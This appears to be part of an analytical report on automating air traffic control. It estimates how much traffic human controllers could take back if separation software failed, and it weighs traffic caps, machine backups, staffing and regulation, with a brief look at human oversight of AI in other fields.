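The same condition gives the most traffic the sector could safely carry before a failure. The table assumes an eight-minute buffer, a 12-minute crossing and a manual level of 15 aircraft.

| Delay before the inflow stops | Time for 45 aircraft to fall to 15 | Most aircraft the sector could carry |
|---|---|---|
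| None | 8 minutes | 45 |
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 |
| 4 minutes | 12 minutes | 22 |

In this example, a four-minute delay removes three quarters of the gain from automation, lowering the limit from 30 aircraft above the manual level to about seven above it. Stopping the inflow faster may therefore help as much as better separation software. The calculation is still optimistic, because it assumes that aircraft entering during the delay also have conflict-free trajectories and leaves no reserve for wind or pilots who respond late.

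Once 15 aircraft remain, managers can let in 1.25 a minute, which keeps the number steady. That is 75 flights an hour instead of 225, so 150 flights an hour have to wait on the ground, hold in the air or take another route. Passengers would face long delays, but the sector would be safe. If the software had to be shown to work before controllers gave aircraft back to it, this reduced service could last for hours.

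### If the neighbours fail or the radio is full

The calculation depends heavily on neighbouring sectors being able to accept aircraft. Those sectors may well use the same software, in which case a shared fault would stop it everywhere at once.

Suppose all nine sectors in a three-by-three block lose the software while each holds 45 aircraft, and the sectors outside the block stop sending traffic in. The middle sector stays full for the first 12 minutes because aircraft from its neighbours replace those that leave. It then takes another eight minutes to fall to 15 aircraft. An eight-minute buffer would therefore run out 12 minutes too early, and about 13 conflicts would arise in the middle sector during those 12 minutes. A controller who solved one a minute would just about keep up on average, with no time for anything else.

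The controllers in the outer sectors would face the same problem while aircraft kept arriving from the middle sector. If they refused those aircraft, the middle controller would have to keep all 45. The obvious solution would be to put the aircraft in holding patterns, circling at levels 1,000 feet apart. A sector 10,000 feet deep has about ten such levels, so 45 aircraft would need five separate patterns. At about 11 seconds per clearance, just giving the pilots their instructions would take more than eight minutes, unless they already had holding instructions stored for such a failure.

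Designers could limit this risk by running different software, or at least different versions, in adjacent sectors. The systems would then be less likely to all fail together, but engineers would have to maintain several of them and make sure they worked with each other.

The radio channel can also become a bottleneck. Suppose data link has failed and the controller has to tell the pilots of 30 departing aircraft by radio to contact the next sector. At 10 seconds each, these calls take five minutes. Six clearances to resolve conflicts take about another minute, which leaves about two of the eight minutes for pilots' questions, repeated calls and silences. If missed calls or wrong readbacks stretched each transfer to 15 seconds, the transfers and clearances would take about eight and a half minutes, and the controller would fall behind.

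If nobody tells a pilot to change frequency, the aircraft still flies into the next sector, but the controller there cannot speak to the crew until they change. The traffic on the first controller's screen would fall as planned, while the next controller received aircraft that nobody could instruct. The software that transfers aircraft between sectors should therefore be able to run without the separation software. If it kept working over data link, the voice channel would be free for urgent clearances.

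### When only part of the software fails

In a partial failure, the software still does some of the work. It may lose one function, such as altitude control, for every aircraft, or it may lose control of only some aircraft.

Diedrich proposes that when the altitude function fails, a warning appears beside each aircraft that the software controls. All of these aircraft pass to the controller within 30 seconds. The display names the aircraft that each one might conflict with and shows how old the failed function's data are. The controller can then switch off the remaining functions or use them only for advice.

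One expert thought that transferring all the aircraft at once would be quicker and safer than many separate transfers, in which the controller might overlook an aircraft. A single transfer does seem to make responsibility clear. However, by the earlier estimate, a controller would need almost two and a half minutes to take in 36 aircraft. For nearly two minutes after the transfer, they would be responsible for traffic they had not finished looking at, so the time buffer has to cover this period as well.

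The experts disagreed about splitting control of a single aircraft, with the controller choosing its altitude and the software its heading. Some thought this could reduce workload, but others found it confusing, and Diedrich concluded that it had no advantage. Three experts also doubted that they could trust the remaining functions once part of the system had failed. Their concern is reasonable because a corrupted flight plan or a failing computer could affect several functions before it stopped any of them.

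Airbus flight controls, which Diedrich uses for comparison, degrade in well-defined steps. In normal operation, computers prevent the pilot from banking too steeply or flying too slowly. As components fail, the controls drop through two intermediate modes that remove some of these protections, and then to a mode in which the control surfaces simply follow the pilot's stick. A final mechanical backup keeps the aircraft level while the computers restart. Pilots can train for each mode, and in every mode they have only one aircraft to fly. Separation software could have equally clear modes, but the last one would not be safe if it left a controller with 45 aircraft.

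### Working some aircraft by hand among automated ones

NASA has tested how many aircraft a controller can manage by hand while software separates others in the same sector. *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, by Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues, examined whether aircraft without data link could share airspace with automated traffic. A partial failure would leave a sector with a similar mix of manually and automatically separated aircraft.

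Two working controllers and two operations supervisors took part, each in up to 12 runs of 45 minutes. The number of aircraft they handled manually rose steadily from about 5 to 20. Software controlled another 0, 15, 30 or 45 aircraft, depending on the run. It detected conflicts among all aircraft on known trajectories and resolved those between two automated aircraft. The controller had to resolve any conflict involving an aircraft without data link, but could ask the software for a solution. Colleagues acting as supervisors turned aircraft away when the load became too high.

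The study used one sector in the Kansas City center, where about 90 percent of flights were level, and a more complex one in the Indianapolis center, where about 80 percent were. Each cell gives the Kansas City figure first.

| Automated aircraft | Aircraft by hand that participants and supervisors judged safe | Mixed conflicts per run | Losses of separation per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 and 17 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
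| 15 | 16 and 15 | 14 and 14 | 0.75 and 0 |
| 30 | 13 and 11 | 22 and 26 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 45 | 10 and 9 | 31 and 45 | 1.0 and 2.0 |

The losses of separation counted here each involved at least one aircraft without data link. With no automated traffic, the controllers accepted every aircraft, although they later judged 17 to be the safe limit. With 45 automated aircraft, they began turning others away as early as 22 minutes into a run. If the number of manually controlled aircraft had risen evenly, they were handling about 12 at that point.

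Automated aircraft thus took up some of the controller's capacity even though software separated them from each other. Over the whole range, the controller could handle roughly one fewer manual aircraft for every six automated ones. The main reasons were mixed conflicts and a shortage of free airspace. As the sector filled, fewer altitudes were free, and controllers had to use more turns.

In a partial failure, software that kept 45 aircraft could therefore return about ten to the controller. Returning 20 would give the controller too many, even though most of the traffic would still be automated. In a planned handback, the software could return a few aircraft first and more as the sector emptied. By these estimates, the controller could be handling about 12 aircraft when 30 automated ones remained, and about 15 when 15 remained.

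A real partial failure would probably be harder to handle than the experiment. The controllers in the experiment had worked aircraft by hand from the start, and the number grew by only one every three minutes. After a real failure, a controller who had only been supervising might have to take over ten at once. The experiment also had only four participants, so its safe limits are rough opinions, and two runs with the same number of aircraft could differ a good deal in difficulty.

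The participants gave a much lower limit for aircraft that were climbing, descending or off their trajectories, whose separation they had to monitor themselves. They thought they could safely manage at most three. This limit presumably applies to traffic as dense as the experiment's, since controllers today handle more than three climbing or descending aircraft. If a fifth of the aircraft in a sector with 45 were changing level, a failure of conflict detection would leave the controller to monitor nine. Kopardekar and colleagues wanted every aircraft to stay on a trajectory that the software could check. They thought the usual method, giving a pilot one heading to leave the route and another to return, was unsuitable for several aircraft at such densities.

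### Asking before the limit

The software may be able to avoid some handbacks if it recognises early that it is approaching a limit. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose that the software then consult the controller, who makes one decision while the software keeps control of the aircraft.

Their example is a crossing conflict between two airliners at the same altitude. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this would bring it too close to the next sector. A left turn is allowed but makes the flight longer. The software cannot ask the neighbouring controller for permission, so it presents the choice to the human controller early enough for them to answer before the aircraft reaches its turning point. The controller can call the neighbouring controller or accept the longer route, and the software carries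 out the decision.

Consultation requires far less of the controller than taking over both aircraft, because the controller has to judge only one question and does not need a full picture of the traffic. It would also keep small problems from leading to takeovers. The only evidence so far is a design exercise in which the researchers modelled a single scripted situation with automation that did not exist. Consultation also works only for limits the software can detect, and it takes time, so it cannot replace the buffer when the software stops without warning.

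### Why the same failure can be easy or hard

Edwards and Lee later interviewed 12 retired controllers from California about failures they had experienced. Their paper, *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, sorts the causes into technology, the environment and people, and concludes that these causes often make each other worse. Edwards and Lee also asked each controller to imagine a sector with 20 aircraft in which data link failed, then one with a large thunderstorm, and then one with both.

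The controllers distinguished expected events from unexpected ones, and gradual events from sudden ones. The hardest to handle were both unexpected and sudden, as equipment failures often are. One controller described the change by saying, "You did have a plan. Now you don't have a plan." An unexpected build-up of traffic allows some time to think. Managers may start planning for a forecast storm a day ahead, and the plan still helps even if the storm arrives early.

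By this account, a failure of separation software would belong to the hardest group by default. Designers could make it easier to handle by providing early warnings and a handback plan that controllers have rehearsed. The time buffer also helps, because it gives people some minutes to plan even when the failure is sudden.

The interviews also show why it is unsafe to test failures only one at a time. Controllers might be able to handle an automation failure or a storm alone, but not both together. In the emptying example, a storm that forced aircraft to detour might lengthen the crossing from 12 minutes to 18, so traffic would take 12 minutes instead of eight to fall from 45 to 15. The storm would also raise the conflict rate and shorten the buffer.

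The controllers were a small group of volunteers speaking from memory, and they had worked with less automation than SESAR or NASA plan. Their accounts are better evidence of what makes recovery difficult than of how much traffic controllers could take back. Several doubted that they could keep up with higher traffic by hand if the automation failed, which agrees with NASA's simulations.

Gariel (2010), in *Toward a graceful degradation of air traffic management systems*, examined failures of communication, navigation and surveillance, and kept aircraft safe by increasing the distance between them. Wider spacing makes sense when controllers know aircraft positions less precisely, but it makes a full sector harder to work. In the random-traffic model, increasing the spacing from 5 to 10 nautical miles doubles the number of conflicts. A sector with 30 aircraft would have to drop to about 21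 to bring conflicts back to the earlier level, so wider spacing has to come with a lower inflow.

Gariel also used avoidance algorithms to compare how well traffic could cope with such failures when arranged in different ways, for example with aircraft following each other at set distances or choosing their own routes. The thesis proposes "degradation maps", which show how difficult it would be to move the current traffic from normal to abnormal operation. These maps could help a supervising controller, and managers could use them to reduce traffic before a failure if the sector had become too hard to take back.

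EUROCONTROL developed the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT) to examine recovery at the design stage. Shorrock and Straeter describe the tool, which they based on published research and their interviews with thirty staff. An analyst imagines that a particular function has failed and works through the context, the cause, the problem as it appears to staff, its effects, the recovery process and the outcome.

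For the 45-aircraft sector, the analyst might start with a power fault on a busy afternoon and ask what the controller would see, whether the neighbours had the same fault and who would stop the inflow. This should uncover missing steps, such as a procedure that relies on a telephone line with the same power supply. RAFT alone cannot establish how many seconds each step takes. Shorrock and Straeter suggested checking its predictions against recovery performance in simulators or live operations, and recommended further work to test and refine it. Subotic and colleagues later proposed quantifying the context of a recovery, which addresses the same gap.

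### Who opens the extra positions

Splitting a sector works today because a second controller is usually available to take half of it. Automation could remove that reserve. Suppose three controllers each work a sector with 15 aircraft, and software then allows the sectors to be merged so that one controller supervises all 45. If the software fails, managers need two more controllers to reopen the original sectors, but they may have merged the sectors so that they could do without those controllers.

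Controllers on a break are the most likely reserve. In NASA's 2010 simulation, 12 controllers shared eight positions, so four were resting at any time. If the software had failed in all eight sectors with 36 aircraft in each, those four could have let the facility split four of the sectors in two, with 18 aircraft in each half. The controllers of the other four sectors would still have had 36 aircraft each.

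If a reserve controller took five minutes to reach the position and two more to learn the traffic, a sector that had stopped its inflow at once would already have fallen from 45 aircraft to about 19. Reserve controllers would therefore help more with restoring service afterwards than with preventing the first losses of separation. Splitting the sector during the first minutes could even make matters worse, because to divide it into three, the controller would have to move about 30 aircraft to new frequencies, which takes five minutes on a channel that is already busy.

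A controller already sitting beside the supervisor could help much sooner. They could call the neighbouring sectors or look for conflicts while the supervisor spoke to pilots, and no aircraft would have to change frequency. In Germany's upper airspace, two controllers share each sector today, one of whom mainly plans. If automation reduced the team to one, the supervisor would lose that immediate help.

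A permanent reserve requires many extra controllers. Keeping one reserve position open all year takes 8,760 hours of work, or about nine controllers if each spends 1,000 hours a year at a position, as in the earlier examples. Two reserve positions in the merged sector would need about 18 controllers, as many as the merger saved. These controllers would also need regular manual practice.

Several merged sectors could share a reserve, which would cost less but would be adequate only if the sectors did not fail together. Managers could also ask controllers to work longer hours after a failure, but Edwards and Lee's interviews suggest that this approach has limits. Controllers said that fatigue, which staff shortages increased, made them slower to plan and to notice problems.

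It may be more practical to limit traffic according to who is on duty. With an eight-minute buffer and a two-minute delay in stopping the inflow, the example sector could carry 30 aircraft with a single controller. Managers might allow more when a second qualified controller is at the position, and fewer at night or during storms. On most days, the sector would then carry less traffic than its software could handle.

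## Whether people should be the fallback

Limiting traffic to a level from which the controllers on duty could recover is a compromise between more cautious and much bolder designs. Designers could cap traffic at what people can handle manually, so that controllers could always take over, but this would give up much of the capacity that automation offers. They could let traffic grow far beyond that level and rely on other machines to take over when the main software fails. Or they could let traffic grow moderately and plan to reduce it after a failure. The choice depends largely on how much of the traffic people could take back and how far anyone can trust a backup machine.

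### The share people could take back

The manual capacity share is the traffic that controllers can handle by hand divided by the traffic an automated sector carries. If controllers can just manage today's traffic by hand, the share at three times that traffic is 1 ÷ 3, or one third. At three times today's traffic, the people in NASA's manual runs lost separation almost once a minute. *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports that DLR's digital controller and human controllers together handled up to 25 percent more traffic in simulations than the maximum now specified for a sector. With 25 percent more traffic, the share is 1 ÷ 1.25, or four fifths.

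The software, which DLR calls DIRC (Digital Interactive Reliable Controller), can give advice and carry out some tasks itself, and its division of work with the human controller can change during a shift. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports that European controllers in the trials could safely and efficiently handle up to 125 percent of declared capacity (the most traffic a sector is supposed to accept). DLR doesn't say in either account how many controllers took part or how many losses of separation occurred, so the 125 percent figure is a developer's claim rather than an established limit.

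Both shares assume that controllers keep today's manual skill. In the earlier model sector, controllers who lacked practice took longer to work each conflict, which cut the maximum number of aircraft one controller could manage by a fifth, from 35 to 28. The same proportional loss would reduce the one-third share to about 27 percent and the four-fifths share to 64 percent.

The four-fifths figure also assumes today's staffing, which DLR wants to change. Two controllers normally share an en route sector in Europe. One talks to the pilots and the other coordinates with neighbouring sectors. DLR designed DIRC to help a single controller do both jobs. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier step, in which one controller had six support tools but no digital controller. It compared this with a normal pair in a simulation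 in autumn 2023. At 80 percent of declared capacity, it found no harm to safety, workload or situation awareness, and estimated that working alone could raise cost efficiency by 40 percent.

Controllers sometimes work a sector alone today, but Hunger and colleagues explain that managers then cut traffic to about half the declared maximum, relieve the controller of some tasks, or both. The share of the maximum that controllers could handle when the software fails therefore depends on who is at the position.

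| Who takes over a sector at 125 percent of declared capacity | Traffic they can work (percent of declared capacity) | Manual capacity share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers | 100 | 80 |
| One controller with the support tools | 80 | 64 |
| One controller without the tools | About 50 | 40 |

These figures are rough. The 80 percent comes from a trial under normal conditions and may not be the most that one well-equipped controller could manage. It also depended on every aircraft having data link and on replies coming about as fast as by voice, so a failure that took out data link would lower the figure. The 50 percent reflects how managers staff sectors today, not a measured limit. Even so, a design that seems to leave people 80 percent of the traffic could leave a lone controller only 40 percent.

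Working alone is risky even without new software. Hunger and colleagues cite the mid-air collision at Überlingen, which investigators attributed partly to the high workload of a controller working alone. A digital controller would reduce that workload on a normal day, but after a complete failure the human controller would be alone again, with more traffic than managers now allow.

### Capping traffic at the manual level

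If a sector never holds more aircraft than the people on duty can separate, the manual capacity share stays at one. Controllers still need time to notice a failure and rebuild their picture of the traffic, but the workload after that is not impossible. Automation could still save fuel, reduce workload and catch some human errors.

The National Research Council came close to this position in 1998. For decisions with more uncertainty and risk, its panel wanted software to suggest a preferred option at most. It also wanted controllers to send the chosen clearance themselves, by hand or by voice, because this would encourage them to review it. A controller who approves and sends every clearance can accept only as much traffic as they have time to consider.

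That cap would be somewhat above the manual level, because good suggestions let people handle more aircraft. But suggestions may not raise the limit much, judging by the losses of separation at NASA's Moderate stage. For controllers to be a reliable fallback, managers would have to set the cap at the number of aircraft they can handle without any tool that might fail at the same time as the separation software, and lower it if their skill declined. If controllers could handle a fifth fewer aircraft, a sector's cap of 18 would have to fall to about 14.

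ARGOS, the Maastricht prototype, would follow this approach in its most automated mode. Diedrich reports that EUROCONTROL intends this mode for sectors with little traffic in which every aircraft has working data link. The software is meant to run unsupervised in this mode, so a controller would still have to be close enough to the position to return in time. Low traffic also gives controllers little practice. In his slides on ARGOS, Hendrickx notes under the heading of COVID that working a position was boring and that controllers had high-intensity training to maintain their competency.

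The main objection to a cap is that it limits traffic every hour but helps only when something fails. In the earlier example of a sector where people can work 15 aircraft and software 45, the cap would hold the flow to 75 flights an hour instead of 225. If the software stopped once in 50,000 hours, the sector would forgo as many as 7.5 million flights for each failure that the cap made manageable. If the software could add only 25 percent to what people can handle, the sector would forgo a little under one million. Both numbers are upper limits, since few sectors are full at night and airlines would not fill every extra slot.

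*Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"*, a study of DLR's system, estimates that delays from air traffic control constraints in Europe cost airlines about €1.9 billion a year, and that employing controllers costs about €2.9 billion. A cap on traffic would forgo only part of the possible savings on delays, because automation could still help where sectors now run below their limits for lack of staff. But savings on employment would be hard to make. With one controller and no dependable tools, the cap would be about half of today's declared capacity, so a service that wanted to keep today's traffic would have to keep the second controller.

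Whether the cap is justified depends on how many collisions a failure would cause without it. Losses of separation are far more common than collisions, and nobody can weigh delays against deaths without knowing how often a loss of separation leads to a collision. The National Research Council recommended models that would predict the likelihood of mid-air collisions from the frequency of losses of separation and near misses. Without such a model, neither supporters nor opponents of a cap can show whether it is worth losing millions of flights.

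### Letting machines back up machines

At three times today's traffic, a human fallback fails almost regardless of training or display design, so designers who want that capacity need another way to keep aircraft apart when the main software stops working. The FAA was already taking this approach around 1980, when it planned Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), in which computers would plan conflict-free paths and send most clearances. Controllers would manage the system, and its safety would depend largely on its ability to keep working despite faults.

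In a 1981 report for the FAA, *Scenarios for Evolution of Air Traffic Control*, Robert Wesson and colleagues at the RAND Corporation criticised the plan. They argued that the better AERA worked, the more complacent its human managers would become and the less often they would question it, so that it could fail without their knowing. They also doubted that engineers could build a fail-safe system of such complexity. They preferred "shared control", in which people stayed involved in decisions and called on the computer for help. Later experiments support the argument about complacency. Computers have improved greatly since 1981, which weakens the doubt about building a fail-safe system but does not settle it.

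Planners of NextGen, the later American modernisation programme, wanted ways to operate after a failure without relying fully on people as the backup. In its roadmap, the SESAR Joint Undertaking similarly expects full automation in certain phases of flight to manage both normal and abnormal situations at least as well as when a human is involved. At level 4, however, the software hands control back to people when it nears its limits. They would therefore receive the cases hardest for the software, which is a demanding role for someone with little else to do.

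Unlike a person, a backup machine does not get bored or forget a skill it never uses, and it can start with a current record of the traffic if engineers keep supplying it with data. Maastricht already uses a backup system for a simpler purpose, which is to restore controllers' displays and flight data. According to Airports International, EUROCONTROL chose Frequentis to supply the controllers' workstations for this separate system, which would mirror the main one so that capacity stayed high after a failure. Controllers still make the separation decisions, so the system is a precedent for duplicating equipment but not for replacing human judgement.

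### Faults that two programs share

The argument for machine backups usually rests on multiplying failure probabilities. Suppose the main program stops once in 50,000 hours and the backup fails to take over once in 1,000 times it is needed. If the two fail independently, they fail together once in 50 million hours. The table applies this to an imaginary region of 400 sectors working around the clock, and shows what happens if a small share of the main program's failures also disable the backup.

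| Main failures that also disable the backup | Average time between double failures in one sector | Double failures in 400 sectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 million hours | One in 14 years |
| 1 percent | 4.6 million hours | One in 16 months |
| 5 percent | 1 million hours | Three or four a year |

If the programs share even 1 percent of their failures, a more reliable backup hardly helps. Reducing the backup's own chance of failing to take over from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would raise the average time between double failures only from 4.6 million hours to about 5 million. Engineers would do better to look for anything that could stop both programs at once.

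Two systems that run the same software can fail together, just as two that share a power supply can. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the system that processes flight plans for NATS, the British air traffic control provider. The backup ran the same software, received the same flight plan and stopped seconds later. Controllers could still separate the aircraft in the air, and NATS restricted the flow of traffic while staff entered flight plans by hand. If an unusual input stopped both copies of a program that separates aircraft, the aircraft that produced it would still be in the sector, and a restart might fail for the same reason.

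Having separate teams write the two programs would avoid identical coding errors. But if both teams worked from a specification that overlooked some situation, both programs could mishandle that situation. They might also use the same wind forecast or the same model of how fast an airliner climbs. In NASA's 2010 simulation, most losses of separation involved climbing or descending aircraft, which suggests that shared prediction errors matter. A backup that made the same poor prediction of a climb would not help prevent such losses.

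DLR's concept shows how easily functions come to depend on each other. *The Automation Evolves*, by Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues, divides the software into small services, such as one that predicts flight paths and one that checks them for conflicts. If one service fails, the others can carry on and only the missing function needs a substitute, which should prevent many small faults from becoming complete failures. However, the requests pass through a central module, so all the services could become unavailable together if that module stopped. The same service can also supply both the digital controller and the human controller's display, so if the conflict checker missed a conflict, the software and the person might miss it for the same reason.

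Two programs can also disagree while both are running. The National Research Council wanted engineers to look specifically for cases where people or systems that must work together receive contradictory information. If the main program rates two aircraft as safe and the backup does not, something has to decide which program to follow. Always following the more cautious one would cause unnecessary turns, and a majority vote among three programs could go wrong if two shared a fault. Asking the controller would make a person the fallback again, and the controller would have perhaps a minute to choose between two programs that both have better information about the traffic.

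### Proving that failures are rare enough

It may be impossible to prove that a backup is reliable enough, even if it is. If a system runs for T hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ T. To show that double failures happen less than once in 50 million hours, they would need 150 million hours without one. The region of 400 sectors would take about 43 years to accumulate that many hours, and strictly the count should restart after any software change that could affect the result.

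Testing the two programs separately and multiplying the results assumes that they fail independently, which is what engineers need to prove. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the main program's failures disable the backup, they would have to observe about 300 such failures with the backup taking over every time. At 70 failures a year across the region, this would take more than four years of flights carrying passengers.

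CANSO reports that Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink, who leads human performance management at the Austrian provider Austro Control, recommends testing automated systems on large sets of past traffic and then running them live alongside operators before activation. She also recommends monitoring them continuously afterwards. The tests before activation should find common faults without exposing anyone to the software's mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about rare faults. In a parallel run, the aircraft follow the controller's clearances, so engineers do not see how the traffic would have developed if the software had been in charge for an hour.

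Proof is just as hard to get for people, because a trial would need thousands of controllers who had never faced a failure. With 45 aircraft in the model sector, a three-minute recovery came too late in 99 percent of failures, so a machine that took over successfully nine times in ten would be far better than a person alone. This is a good reason to prefer a machine backup in a sector that already holds 45 aircraft, but it doesn't justify raising traffic to that level.

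Designers can also give the backup a smaller task. It only has to keep aircraft apart until enough of them have left the sector, not give them efficient routes or run the sector for a whole day. If a working backup stopped once in 1,000 hours, it would have a one in 5,000 chance of stopping during a 12-minute crossing. Software with few functions would be easier to check than a copy of the main program and less likely to share its errors. But it would sit unused for years, so engineers would have to test regularly whether it still worked.

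### How far the software has come

A machine backup also works only if software can do the controller's job. Project Bluebird has tested this more realistically than most research, by having NATS instructors grade two AI agents on an adapted version of the basic course for trainees. Each agent took three half-hour exams that its developers had not seen beforehand, according to Carvell and colleagues. A certified assessor then gave an overall grade for each skill.

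One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. The other, Falcon, represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, and adjusts them to find safe and efficient routes. Hawk took the exams again after its developers revised it.

| Agent and exam date | Skills that met the standard | Skills that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
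| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved quickly once its developers had the assessor's comments. In January, for example, some aircraft left the sector at the wrong level, and in August none did. Neither agent passed, because a candidate must be satisfactory in every skill. The exams also left out radio communication and human factors, and the course is only the first stage of a controller's training.

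The agents failed on safety because they did not always ensure separation, although the assessor recorded no loss of separation for Falcon and noted that Hawk had maintained it throughout. Hawk gave one unsafe clearance and on six occasions left aircraft where a slow pilot or a change in the wind might have brought them too close. The difference between maintaining and ensuring separation matters more when a controller may have to take over than it does while the software works. If separation is not ensured when the software stops, the controller has no dependable time buffer.

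Falcon and Hawk use very different methods, but both fell short on safety for much the same reason. They had access to the same information and gave instructions through the same interface, and neither method fully captured what the instructors considered a safe clearance. Two agents are too few to show how often this would happen, but the example suggests that different methods do not guarantee that two programs will have independent weaknesses.

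The exams are also far from proving reliability. Three half-hour runs without a loss of separation are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to two losses an hour. The instructors' judgement adds much information beyond this rate, because they can recognise a dangerous technique before it causes a loss. In a separate check, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 scenarios, and they were about as consistent with each other when grading software as when grading human trainees. Carvell and colleagues conclude that automated decisions in air traffic control still seem distant.

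### Carrying more and shedding the excess

An option between the cap and the machine backup is to carry somewhat more traffic than controllers can handle and clear the excess before the time buffer runs out. The manual capacity share shows when this could work. In the earlier example, with a 12-minute crossing, a two-minute delay in stopping the inflow and an eight-minute buffer, a sector can carry at most twice the manual level.

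DLR's 25 percent is well within that limit if two controllers take over. Traffic in the sector would take 2.4 minutes to fall to the manual level, or 4.4 minutes with the delay. One controller with working support tools would need about 6.3 minutes, but one without them would need 9.2, which is more than the buffer allows. Whether a moderate increase in traffic is safe can therefore depend on whether a second controller is there.

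The fallbacks that Gerdes and colleagues propose for DLR's system have this problem. If the digital controller fails, the human controller would go back to working alone with advanced tools. If these tools also fail, the sector would return to the conventional arrangement of two controllers, with better displays. Yet the concept is meant to do without the second controller on a normal day. Gerdes and colleagues warn that going from two controllers to one without enough automation would overload the one who remained.

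The fallbacks for individual functions are more convincing. If data link stops, the controller speaks to pilots by radio. If the software can no longer solve conflicts, the controller can drag a point on an aircraft's path across the display until the path turns green, showing that it is free of conflicts. The controller chooses the path and the software checks it, so this works only while the software can still do the checking. Each fallback also adds work when the controller has the least time.

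Nobody seems to have worked out a fallback for the whole sector. Diedrich lists as an open question how to handle sector capacity if DLR's digital controller fails completely and the extra capacity it provided disappears. He also asks how much traffic would be acceptable for the software alone and for the software and controller together. These questions should be answered before anyone estimates the capacity gain, because a sector that can carry 125 percent while the software works may have to carry less traffic to remain safe if the software stops.

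The calculation fails if neighbouring sectors lose the same software and cannot accept the excess traffic. This is less dangerous with a moderate increase than with 3x, because each sector is only a little over its limit. But the increase may not stay moderate. Once sectors have run at 125 percent for some years without a failure, managers will come under pressure to allow 150 percent, and the reserve of controllers will look more like a waste of money with each year that passes without trouble.

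If automation increases traffic by about a quarter, shedding traffic looks like the most reasonable of these plans, provided that two practised controllers are available and the neighbouring sectors can help. If traffic triples, a machine would first have to keep the aircraft apart, and controllers could at best take over the remaining traffic later.

### What controllers and regulators accept

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) holds that the controller must remain the key element of the system and keep overall control of it. Its policy calls for safeguards that keep controllers active in using automation. The experiments on monitoring support this demand, though controllers also have an interest in keeping their jobs. Following the policy would rule out a sector in which one person watches software separate 45 aircraft, even if that person is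 called a controller.

The American government also takes a cautious public position for now. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, promised in September 2026 "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI, as Ryan reports in *Duffy* (2026). He said AI would give controllers information, such as routes around bad weather. Such software leaves separation decisions to people. But Duffy was describing the initial use of AI and did not set a limit on what the FAA might do later.

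The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much human agency and oversight remain, and its roadmap has six levels, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking. The rules EASA put out for consultation in November 2025 covered AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Rules for more autonomous systems, which seem to include SESAR's level 4, were to follow. EASA and IFATCA both took part in the DLR project that developed DIRC, but this does not mean that either would accept one controller working at 125 percent of declared capacity.

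The National Research Council would limit software to suggesting a preferred option, but would let it go further if designers prevented the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, ensured recovery from failure, and provided a way to resolve conflicts if separation was lost. These conditions are stricter than a requirement for human oversight, because a supervisor who can reject any single clearance has oversight of the software but may still be unable to replace it. Regulators could show the difference by requiring each provider to state the manual capacity share for every automated sector, based on the staff actually on duty, and to explain what would keep the remaining aircraft apart.

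## Taking back other functions run by AI

Other organisations could also be asked how much of their work people could take back from AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments may hand so much work to AI that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, perhaps irreversibly. This could happen without a breakdown, with each AI system still doing what its users asked while the institutions around it stopped depending on people.

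Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms away from close human oversight, because firms that insist on it would lose ground to firms that don't. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. An air traffic centre that did this would stop teaching manual control years before the software arrived, so its controllers' ability to take over would weaken before the software was even in use.

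*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this argument and similar scenarios, which it says all assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. An organisation does not need to settle this dispute to investigate the narrower question of whether people could take back a particular function.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight and uses air traffic control as one of four worked examples. It describes three forms of effective oversight and treats handover, in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, as the least demanding. This ranking seems wrong for a very full sector, where a controller might well catch a single error but could not take over 45 aircraft.

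Gaube and colleagues write that infeasible oversight is almost unheard of in air traffic control. In their example, controllers can disable an AI function and return to manual procedures. Many organisations also keep basic backup systems that do just enough for every aircraft to land. The claim fairly describes today's service, but it can't be applied to a service that has grown beyond what controllers can handle.

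### Four questions about a handback

The air traffic evidence suggests four questions about any function that an organisation has given to AI:

1. How long is it safe if nobody acts?
2. How much of the volume can people handle?
3. Can demand be stopped?
4. Are enough practised people still employed?

Two of Gaube and colleagues' other examples show how much the answers can vary. In one, software scores recorded job interviews, and a hiring manager can ignore the scores and assess the applicants independently. In the other, software adjusts the insulin of a person with type 1 diabetes, who can suspend the software and return to manual dosing. The times in the table are rough judgements.

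| | Sector with 45 aircraft | Scoring job applicants | Insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe time if nobody acts | Minutes | Days or weeks | Probably hours |
| Share people can handle | About a third | Depends on the number of applicants | All of it |
| Stopping demand | Only for aircraft that have not yet entered | Possible, by closing applications | Impossible |
| Practised people | Controllers who still work traffic by hand | Hiring managers | The patient or a carer |

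A good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. Nobody can pause the body's need for insulin, but each user has only one patient to treat, so returning to manual dosing is realistic. A hiring manager with 2,000 applications may be able to assess only a small share of them each week, but this causes delays rather than accidents. The full sector is so difficult because it stays safe for only a short time without control and controllers can handle only a small share of its traffic manually.

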